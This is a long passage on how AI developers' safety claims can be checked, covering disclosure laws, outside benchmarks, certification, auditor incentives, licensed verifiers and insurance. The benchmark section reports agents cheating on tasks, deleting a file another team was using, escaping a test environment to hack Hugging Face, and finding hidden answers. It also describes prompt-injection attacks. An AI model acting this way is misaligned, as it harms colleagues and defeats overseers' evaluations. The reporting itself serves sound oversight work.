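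Under California's law, each company writes its own framework and chooses its own tests. Two companies can both obey the law and publish documents that are hard to compare, because there is no common grade like the ones health inspectors give restaurants. The law also exempts developers below a revenue threshold from its strictest duties. This spares start-ups some paperwork, but small developers are also the most tempted to free-ride.

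Under the European Union's AI Act, developers give much of the information to regulators instead of the public. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, with some exceptions for older models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which can ask for technical documentation. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the code of practice send the office their frameworks and a report on each model. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

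This arrangement lets companies share sensitive details they would never publish. European regulators may therefore be able to tell careful developers from lax ones while European customers still treat them alike. Mistral, for example, signed the whole code but came last in the Future of Life Institute's July index. A hospital in Lyon would learn of the signature more easily than of anything Mistral sent to the regulators.

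### Testing models without the developer's help

Outsiders who can test a developer's models do not have to wait for it to publish. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks and has separate reports on 78 models. Most public data on the safety of AI models had come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch article.

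One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to score well on a task instead of doing it properly. Gray Swan put AI agents through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows the share of runs in which some of the models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The figures come from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

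| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

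All four developers had signed the White House accord two months earlier. A buyer who knew only that a developer had signed it could have ended up with an agent that almost never cheats or one that cheats more than half the time.

Knowing the developer's name would not have helped buyers much with Google, because its models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, nearly as wide a spread as the one across all the signers. A company's name can therefore cover both good and bad products, as a pledge does. If buyers judge Gemini 3.8 Flash by what they have heard about Gemini 4 Neon, Google benefits from Neon's reputation while selling Flash, which has a much worse record. This is not free-riding between developers, but it makes individual reputation less likely to solve the problem. The models also change quickly. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging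 Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, yet by November the company had the model with the lowest cheating rate.

The small differences in the table are uncertain. Faisal reports that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its rank relative to Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap between 8 and 62.8 percent.

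Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though they don't imply that the results are wrong.

### Choosing which results to show

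The models rank differently on different tests. Google did best on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An attacker who tried fifteen different attacks had a 2.3 percent chance of breaking Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (InternetUA). OpenAI and Google could each look like the safest developer by truthfully advertising different results, cheating rates for OpenAI and resistance to hidden instructions for Google.

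A developer that publishes only its best test result will nearly always have something impressive to publish, even if its model is ordinary. Suppose a developer runs 17 unrelated tests, and its model has a one-in-four chance of landing in the top quarter on each. The chance that it lands there at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or more than 99 percent. The remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the tests before anyone sees the results.

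Developers can also report selectively through their choice of words. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a private version of the same report expressed less certainty, giving a best estimate just below two and calling a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The public sentence may well have been true, but "about two" would have been more informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at the time was low. They also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold,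 which nobody could have judged from the public sentence.

### Learning to pass the test

Once a score affects sales, developers have a reason to raise it by any means available. The easiest way may be to train a model on questions like those in the test. The model then improves on the questions testers are known to ask but not on others. Tech Against Terrorism suspected roughly this of the models it tested.

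A model can also pass an evaluation by finding the answers, even if its developer didn't intend it to. NIST reviewed records of past evaluations and found agents that had solved tasks with information they were not supposed to have. In one kind of case, an agent being tested on fixing a software fault found the fix that programmers had already made, so its score measured how well it could search. NIST warned that its review could have missed other cases.

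Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. This protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the questions are fair. Los Angeles could publish its restaurant inspection rules without undermining the inspections, because cleaning a kitchen to pass still makes it clean.

### When secrecy has a safety reason

Outside evaluators cannot learn from tests of public models how fast a company's unreleased research is moving or how well it guards its weights, so they need access to internal information. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying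 it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

There is a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing the evidence could help less careful developers catch up if it showed which methods had made Anthropic faster. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous rather than merely valuable. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the company about the redactions in late November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4, giving both reasons and declining to show the committee the full report. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

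A good reason for secrecy weakens the unravelling argument, because customers can't assume that a silent developer is hiding bad conduct when a lax developer can give the same reason as a careful one. METR's terms with Anthropic partly address this. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether any findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. California's law similarly requires a developer that redacts its published documents to describe and justify the redactions, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers can then see where the gaps are, though they have to trust METR about what the hidden evidence showed.

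The episode also shows that partial openness can put a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave evaluators access and received a letter from Parliament about what it had held back. A developer that refused METR any access would have had nothing to redact and might have received no letter. Byrne's committee could reduce that disadvantage by asking every leading developer the same questions.

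## Certification by outside bodies

Few of the people who rely on AI models could judge the evidence that METR saw, even if Anthropic published all of it. A certifier examines such evidence for them and gives a short verdict. It can look at confidential material, such as how a company guards its model weights, and a buyer such as a school doesn't need an expert to interpret the result. But buyers have to trust the certifier, and the verdict leaves out detail.

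### Certifying a process, a model or a company

The best-known certificate for AI developers covers their procedures. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, which requires a company to have a management system for AI. The company must assign responsibility for risks, assess how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Outside auditors check the management system, and a certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Amazon's cloud division announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Google and Microsoft also have certificates for some of their AI products.

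The standard does not require any particular test result, such as a maximum rate at which a model may help with a cyberattack. A company could follow the standard's procedures, find that its model often answers dangerous requests, decide that the risk is acceptable and keep its certificate. Yet "certified AI" sounds like a claim about the AI itself rather than about the company's procedures. Buyers may also overlook how much a certificate covers. Amazon's first certificate applied to four named services, so it was not evidence about any others.

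A process certificate is still some evidence of care, since a careful developer is more likely to have one. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 90 percent of careful developers and 70 percent of lax ones hold the certificate. A buyer who sees it should raise their estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50 percent to 56 percent. Someone who takes the certificate as proof of safe behavior gives the lax holders trust they haven't earned. Responsible Care's audits of management systems had the same limitation.

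*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) reports that audits of procedures are the most common kind in current regulation. Only audits that measure what AI systems do, or look for ways they fail, give direct evidence about the systems. These audits are expensive, and many of the people who can do them work for the large AI companies.

A certificate for a model's tested behavior can be much more specific. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a certifier can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Certifying at that confidence level that a model answers fewer than one in 1,000 requests for help with a chemical weapon would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. The certifier would have to repeat the work for each kind of harm, and the result would apply only to requests like those in the tests.

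A certificate for a single model would apply only to the version tested. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and argues for overseeing the company instead. A certificate for the whole company could cover its research practices and the models it uses internally, which customers never see. However, it could hide large differences between a company's products, like those Gray Swan found among Google's models.

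### Where to set the pass mark

Most certificates only show that a company or product reached some minimum. The six developers from the earlier examples, five with care of 0.8 and one with 0.2, illustrate the minimum's effect. Suppose a certifier can measure care perfectly and charges nothing, and outsiders assume any developer without a certificate has care of 0.2. As before, care of *q* costs q²/2.

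If the pass mark is 0.2, all six developers pass. Outsiders still value each at the average of 0.7, so nothing changes.

If the pass mark is 0.5, the lax developer can no longer pass without effort. Without the certificate, it nets only 0.18. If it raises its care to exactly 0.5, the average for certified developers becomes 0.75, and it nets 0.625 after subtracting 0.125 for the care. It has no reason to exceed the pass mark, because additional care would raise the average by only a sixth as much. The careful developers also gain, each netting 0.43 instead of 0.38.

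But a careful developer could do better still by cutting its care to 0.5. The average would fall to 0.7, and the developer would net 0.575. If all five chose 0.5, each would net 0.375, and average care would be lower than the 0.7 the industry had before the certificate. Even without it, careful developers could gain by cutting their care to 0.2. The certificate slightly weakened this temptation and stopped the decline at 0.5.

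The table compares a careful developer's income when it keeps its care at 0.8 with its income when it alone cuts back. The last row is for a certificate with two grades, one for care of at least 0.8 and one for care of at least 0.5.

| Certificate | Net with care of 0.8 | Care after cutting back | Net after cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None, or a pass mark of 0.2** | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| **Pass mark of 0.5** | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
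| **Pass mark of 0.8** | 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| **Grades at 0.5 and 0.8** | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

A pass mark of 0.8 and a graded certificate both make care worthwhile. In this example, they also lead the lax developer to raise its care to 0.8, because it would net 0.48 at that level and at most 0.375 at any lower one.

The case for a high mark is weaker if care costs the lax developer more than it costs the others. Suppose it costs three times as much. With a pass mark of 0.5, the developer would still raise its care to 0.5, because it would net 0.375 with the certificate and 0.14 without it. With a pass mark of 0.8, it would lose money by qualifying, so it would stay at 0.2 and sell its model without a certificate. Buyers who look for certificates would know to avoid that model, but those who don't would be using a worse model than under the lower mark.

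Grades don't solve this problem either. The lower grade would be worth only 0.5 to the lax developer, because the careful ones would all be in the higher grade. After subtracting the cost of care, it would net 0.125, so it would do better to stay at 0.2. With a single pass mark of 0.5, the lax developer would benefit from the trust placed in careful developers, which would make improving worthwhile. A certifier may therefore have to choose between getting the weakest developer to improve and giving the others a reason to stay well above the minimum.

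Manufacturers of household appliances respond to pass marks much as the example predicts. In *Bunching with the Stars*, the economist Sébastien Houde found that American refrigerator models cluster at the efficiency level that the government's Energy Star label requires. Grades also need revising as products improve. So many appliances reached the top of the European Union's energy label that the EU added the grades A+, A++ and A+++, before returning to a stricter scale from A to G in 2021. AI models improve faster than refrigerators, so grade boundaries would need revising more often.

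### Certificates that only some buyers can read

Even an accurate certificate does little for a careful developer if customers don't understand it. In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) modeled two AI companies that can each offer a basic model or a more reliable one. The reliable model is slower and costs more to run. Its developer can buy a truthful certificate, but only some customers know what it means, and the rest choose mainly by price and speed.

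Suppose that the reliable model saves each customer $10 a month in errors, loses them $2 in waiting time and costs its developer $3 more per customer. The overall gain is $5 per customer. If 30 percent of customers understand the certificate, customers see an average advantage of only $1 (0.3 × $10 − $2). Under Zhang and colleagues' formulas, a company whose rival sells the basic model earns more from the reliable one only if this advantage exceeds the extra $3. More than half of the customers would therefore have to understand the certificate, even before counting the company's spending on development and certification.

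Both companies can get stuck selling the basic model, even though customers and companies together would be better off if one of them sold the reliable model. This can happen when every certificate is honest and nobody is free-riding, because safety isn't profitable enough. The unravelling argument doesn't help the careful company here, because the economic model leaves out customers who grow suspicious when a certificate is missing.

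The share of customers who can understand a certificate probably varies widely. A bank can pay someone to work out whether ISO/IEC 42001 covers the model it wants to buy, while a parent choosing a chatbot probably won't look it up. A standard format with a few clear grades would help the parent more than a long audit report. Zhang and colleagues also found that making companies liable for errors can narrow the conditions under which both sell the basic model. Liability gives a company a reason to improve its model even if no customer understands the difference.

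The value of a certificate also depends on how well a shared reputation already works. Krupka, Lyon and Mitra (2026) found in *Credence Goods in Markets with Collective Reputation* that certification may add little when buyers place a high value on hidden quality, the group's reputation already discourages fraud, and the market for low-quality goods is small. It may help most when buyers place a low value on hidden quality, or when high-quality goods make up about half the market. Many people choosing an AI model seem to care more about its abilities than its safety, which is closer to the conditions where certification may help most. However, these customers won't pay much extra for a certified model, so developers may need another reason to seek certification.

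### What happens when companies pay their auditors

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a certifier with no competitors may profit most by revealing almost nothing about those it certifies. Suppose such a certifier approves all six developers in the earlier example. Buyers value certified developers at 0.7 and would assume care of 0.2 from any developer without a certificate. Each developer would then pay up to 0.5 for a certificate, even though it wouldn't help buyers tell careful developers from lax ones.

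Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know, but the certifiers in his model never lie. Where certifiers can be lenient, competition may have the opposite effect, because a company can choose the most lenient one. TRUSTe depended on fees from the websites it certified, and bond issuers paid the agencies that gave high ratings to mortgage securities before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

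The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about the same size and followed them for two years. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

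1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors wanted plants to pass without reporting suspiciously low levels.

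Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report that a plant met a standard when it didn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they became more truthful only where the new rules applied. They evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to report it. Plants in the new system also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

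The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from central payment or back-checks. A regulator with the power to punish the plants would also read the reports, which gave the plants a reason to respond that AI developers may lack. And a developer that disliked its auditor could leave a voluntary scheme, an option the plants did not have.

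Back-checks would work for some parts of AI safety. For example, a second team can put the same dangerous requests to a model and compare the refusal rates. A judgment about whether a company's managers take safety seriously would be harder to check, because two honest auditors could reach different conclusions. The auditors that the White House accord requires will face the same conflict of interest as auditors under Gujarat's usual system, at least to the extent that each company chooses and pays its own.

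### How to reward an AI auditor

Bova and colleagues found that trying to motivate auditors by paying them for every unsafe company they catch can be self-defeating. In their model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. AI companies see this choice and then decide how safe to be. A good auditor catches an unsafe company with some probability, while a poor one never does. The government cannot tell the two apart directly.

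Suppose that good methods cost an auditor 1 more than it can recover in fees, that good auditors catch 60 percent of unsafe companies, and that the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each company caught. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches none and loses 1. A poor auditor also catches none, but it spends nothing and breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing in good methods, and companies become unsafe again. Raising the bounty would not help, because a good auditor would still have no unsafe companies to catch.

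Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back if the auditor fails to catch an unsafe company. With the same numbers, a good auditor keeps the 1.2 and comes out 0.2 ahead. A poor auditor faces unsafe companies, misses them and has to return the payment, so it earns nothing. The payment only has to be larger than the extra cost of good methods.

The government's payment to auditors has to be much larger if companies would behave unsafely whatever the auditor did. In Bova and colleagues' formula, a good auditor then keeps its payment only 36 percent of the time (0.6²), so a payment of 1.2 is worth just 0.43 to it. The government would have to pay about 2.8 to make good methods worthwhile for the auditor. But a payment that high would also attract strict auditors to products that pose little danger, and they would slow down harmless work.

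The arrangement depends on the government finding out later which companies were unsafe. That is plausible for common failures, such as chatbots that give harmful medical advice, but much less so for rare disasters or thefts that nobody detects. The model has 50 AI companies, and the benefits were weaker with around ten, which is closer to the number of leading developers. The model also assumes that companies can tell how good their auditor is, since a good auditor would not deter them otherwise.

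### Licensing private verifiers

Several proposals would have governments license private bodies to check AI developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, has developed one called "regulatory markets". Governments would set the safety results they want and license private regulators to achieve them, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators. These regulators could update their methods faster than a legislature can change a law, and competition would give them a reason to.

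Ball proposes a voluntary version in which developers that opt in and meet their private regulator's standards would be protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse their models. This would give careful developers a reason to join even if the public ignores the certificate. It could also attract developers whose models are unusually easy to misuse, because they face the greatest risk of lawsuits. Their admission would depend on how strict the private regulators were, and Ball includes safeguards against regulators competing for developers by lowering their standards.

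The nonprofit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the proposal, turned it into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The bills usually call the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). The table shows how the main American laws and proposals use them, based on the AI Frontiers article and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

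| Law or proposal | Who checks developers | What follows from the check | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 813** | Private bodies that the attorney general accredits | A shield from tort liability | Failed |
| **Connecticut's AI law** | Up to five IVOs, in a pilot lasting several years | Help in court, but not complete protection | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| **Federal FRONTIER Act** | Licensed IVOs | Reports to federal overseers, who could block dangerous models | Before Congress |
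| **Federal MONITOR Act** | IVOs | Government approval, which a model needs before release | Before Congress |
| **Federal SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government can block a model's release | Discussion draft |

Connecticut's pilot could produce the first direct evidence about competing AI verifiers. The state would have reason to worry if its five verifiers passed very different shares of applicants, or if developers left the strict ones for the lenient ones. But with few applicants, such a pattern could take years to appear.

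The version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July described how federal licensing might work. Its IVO requirement covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An IVO would assess such a developer's safety framework, its management and how it monitors and reduces risks. Smaller developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own frameworks. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither it nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other.

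Under the July version, a model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard is hard to apply consistently. Two IVOs could estimate a model's dangers identically and still disagree about whether it should pass, because one might expect it to speed up drug research enormously and the other might expect modest gains. A developer would prefer the more optimistic IVO. The standard would also let a very useful model pass with more risk than a less useful one, so two certified models would not necessarily be equally safe.

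An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to fall short. It could keep the license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles the incentive Bova and colleagues recommend, because in both cases the verifier keeps a benefit unless it misses something. But losing a license is a heavier penalty than returning a payment, and a government with only a few licensed IVOs might hesitate to impose it.

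The licensing office would need enough staff to discover such failures. The July version defined the office's head in one sentence, as an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticized how little that version provided for the office.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Unlike the July version, it would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, the meaning of an IVO's approval could depend largely on which IVO gave it.

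### Should insurers do the checking?

The main objection to these schemes, which Gujarat's experience suggests, is that certifiers would have a reason to be lenient. In the versions that AI Frontiers examined, developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them, so an IVO known for denying certification might soon lose its customers.

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends IVOs by comparing them to the independent checks on aircraft, medicines and company accounts. These comparisons support different arrangements. A government agency decides whether a drug company may sell a medicine, but public companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, so auditing has the same conflict of interest as the IVO model. American aviation regulators had let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018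 and 2019.

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the developer's risk. Suppose a policy pays $1 billion after a serious accident, and the yearly chance of one is 1 percent for each of five careful developers and 4 percent for a lax one. The expected cost is $10 million a year for each careful developer and $40 million for the lax one. An insurer that could not tell them apart would have to charge each at least $15 million. A rival that could identify the careful developers might offer them cover for $12 million, leaving the first insurer with the lax one. Insurers therefore have a reason to compete by inspecting more closely, and a careful developer pays a lower premium even if its customers know nothing about safety.

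Insurance works less well for the largest risks. If an accident could do $100 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has little reason to care about the other $99 billion. It would charge the same premium to a developer whose accidents would cost $1 billion as to one whose accidents would cost $100 billion. Insurers would also learn slowly, because at the accident rates in the example, the six developers together would have one serious accident about every 11 years. Until then, an insurer that underestimated the danger would look more efficient than its competitors and attract more customers.

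Buyers and insurers might also demand audits that no law requires. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded a nonprofit that calls for independent safety audits. He told Fortune (2026) that large businesses could insist on them before buying AI models, and that insurers or investors could apply similar pressure. This would help most with developers that sell to large businesses, and least with an obscure company that offers a chatbot to families through an app store.

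Supporters of IVOs answer that licensing gives the government control over lenient verifiers. Fathom emphasizes that the July version of the FRONTIER Act held developers and verifiers to one public standard and let the government revoke a verifier's license if its work failed. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the developer, the tester and the body that sets the standard would all be separate. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that convenes companies and civil society groups, recommends further checks on AI auditors, including regular competence tests, public registers, published disciplinary decisions and insurance against their own mistakes.

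These safeguards should make IVOs more reliable than TRUSTe was. But when serious failures are rare, the threat of losing a license has the same weakness as insurance, because a lenient IVO could earn fees for years before an accident exposed it. Back-checks, in which the licensing office repeats a sample of each IVO's tests, would expose it sooner.

Another reply is that IVOs would examine something more useful than a company's promises. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom staff member compares the work of IVOs to independent crash testing. Testing the product itself would avoid the problem with process certificates. However, the July version of the FRONTIER Act also had IVOs assess frameworks and management, and it gave smaller developers only an audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Customers would need to know which kind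 of check a developer had passed.

Lawmakers could also keep private verifiers but stop developers from choosing their own. As in Gujarat, a regulator could assign verifiers at random and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. IVOs would then have less reason to please the companies they check, but they would also stop competing for customers by developing better methods, and that competition is a large part of the case for having several IVOs. A verifier new to a company might also need months to understand it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that a simpler option is a government body, which could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors because there are only about five leading developers to assess.

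## Minimum standards, exclusion and collective penalties

A developer that fails a certifier's tests can still sell its model to people who don't look for a certificate. Besides informing buyers, a government or an industry group can require a minimum level of care, expel members that fall short, make developers pay for one another's accidents, or punish false claims about safety.

### A minimum that every firm might want

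Winfree and McCluskey found that a minimum standard can leave every firm better off when buyers cannot trace quality to a particular firm. In the earlier example of six firms under one name, no firm would raise its care from 0.13 to 0.8 on its own, but a rule that made all of them do so would eventually raise each firm's net income from 0.12 to 0.48.

The firms would pay for the extra care immediately, but buyers would learn about it gradually, so the benefit would be delayed. With the same numbers, each firm loses money for about ten months and earns more than before the rule only after about 19 months. A company that needs to impress investors this year might therefore oppose a standard that would make it richer in the long run.

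Firms with higher costs may have better reasons to object. Suppose, as before, that care costs one lax developer three times as much as it costs the others. Under a legal minimum of 0.8, that developer would have to spend 0.96 to earn 0.80, so it would leave the market. That would end its free-riding, but it would also remove a competitor. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that critics suspect the two companies want safety rules partly to protect themselves from smaller rivals. A rule can both end free-riding and remove competitors, so the companies' motives are a poor guide to whether it is good.

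McQuade and colleagues also found that minimum standards improve welfare in markets where shoppers can never identify the producer. Buyers do know the names of famous AI developers, so the case for a minimum there depends more on the harm their models could do to people who never bought them. Lawmakers who take that harm into account might reasonably set the minimum higher than the companies would choose.

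### When a rule binds the wrong company

Many companies adapt a general-purpose model for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. A regulator might set a minimum safety standard only for these companies, since they sell the finished product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can make the product less safe.

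In their model, the regulator first announces the minimum. The model maker then decides how much safety and performance to build in, the specialist adds more of each, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest example, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 1, which they split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each company adds 0.25, for a total of 0.50, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

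Now suppose the regulator requires specialists to sell products with safety of at least 0.40. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule makes it less safe. The model maker knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 no matter how safe the model is to begin with. If the maker adds no safety, its share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves the 0.0625 it was spending, so it ends up with 0.20 instead of 0.1875. The specialist then has to add all the safety itself, and it stops at exactly 0.40.

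The table shows what follows from the same formulas under other rules. The incomes include what each company earns from the product's performance.

| Rule | Safety the maker adds | Safety the specialist adds | Safety of the product | Maker's income | Specialist's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| **Specialist must reach 0.40** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
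| **Specialist must reach 0.60** | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| **Maker must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the specialist lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some rule of this kind backfires for a broad class of costs, provided that each company would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. In their simulations, letting the companies renegotiate their revenue split did not prevent this. Rules that bind only the model maker never backfired.

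Strong rules for both companies can raise both incomes, as the last row shows. Without a rule, the two could promise each other to add more safety, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The maker expects this, so it doesn't keep its own promise unless a law makes the specialist's believable.

The model assumes a single AI maker. In practice, a specialist that had to fix a careless maker's AI at its own expense might buy from a more careful supplier, which would weaken the effect. The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety the maker leaves out. A company selling software to clinics can add a filter for bad medical advice, but it cannot prevent theft of the AI's weights from the maker's offices. A rule for specialists would leave undone any work that only the maker can do. The maker here free-rides on another company's legal duty rather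 than on a safety label, but it could free-ride on both if it also displayed a label.

### Punishing a cheat by cheating too

Winfree and McCluskey also considered a trigger strategy, a remedy that a group could use without a regulator. Every firm keeps its quality high as long as the others do. If one cheats, the rest lower their quality too, and both the shared reputation and the cheat's profits collapse.

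The threat can be a strong deterrent. Suppose the six firms have all agreed to care of 0.8, and one quietly cuts its own to 0.13. If nobody reacted, that firm would eventually net 0.68 instead of 0.48. If the other five responded by cutting their care to 0.13, all six would end up with 0.12. With these numbers, cheating benefits the firm only if it expects to go undetected for about seven years.

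When apple growers punish one another this way, shoppers get worse apples. If AI developers did the same, five careful companies would stop testing their models properly because a sixth had, putting their users in danger. A false alarm would have the same result as a real offence. Competitor-relative clauses carry the same risk. The threat would also be hard to believe from a company whose staff joined because they care about safety, and it would do little to deter a small developer whose income doesn't depend mainly on the industry's reputation.

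### Why a group that expels cheats can grow

Expulsion punishes a member that cheats without making anyone else's product worse. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, found that members have more reason to invest in quality as a group grows if the group can observe every member's investment and expel those that don't invest. This reverses the usual effect of group size. Buyers can learn much more from the combined record of many firms that all meet the same standard than from one small firm's record.

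Suppose a careful firm makes a good product nine times in ten and a lax firm half the time, and that a good product is worth 1 to buyers. Buyers start out thinking that half of all groups are careful, and have then seen one product from each member. The table shows how much extra revenue a firm can expect from its next product by being careful.

| Firms in the group | Group expels lax members | Group cannot tell who is lax |
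|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **2** | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| **6** | 0.26 | 0.05 |

If taking care costs 0.20, a firm on its own would not do it, and neither would a member of a group that monitors nobody. In a group of six firms that expels cheats, every firm would take care. Fishman and colleagues found that a group can improve quality even without monitoring, but only if investment makes a large difference to the product and the group is not too big.

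Some evidence fits the model. *Collective Brands* (2015), a later version of the paper, cites an experiment by Huck and Lünser in which more sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when they knew only the record of the seller they bought from. Average quality fell as the number of sellers rose. Among Italian wines, a brand's reputation tended to be better the more bottles it had and worse the more producers it had.

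Well-known AI developers would gain less from this effect for everyday problems, because millions of people already see how their chatbots behave. For rare disasters, even a famous developer has almost no record, so a group's longer record could help. But the group would have to inspect its members to catch lax ones, since waiting for a disaster would defeat the purpose.

### A FINRA for AI developers

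The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members, American brokerage firms. It can expel a firm, which then generally has to stop dealing with the public. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains that FINRA's power comes from a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

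In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body for AI. Independent experts would review models, the industry would pay, and the federal government would supervise. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a version with no government oversight. The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

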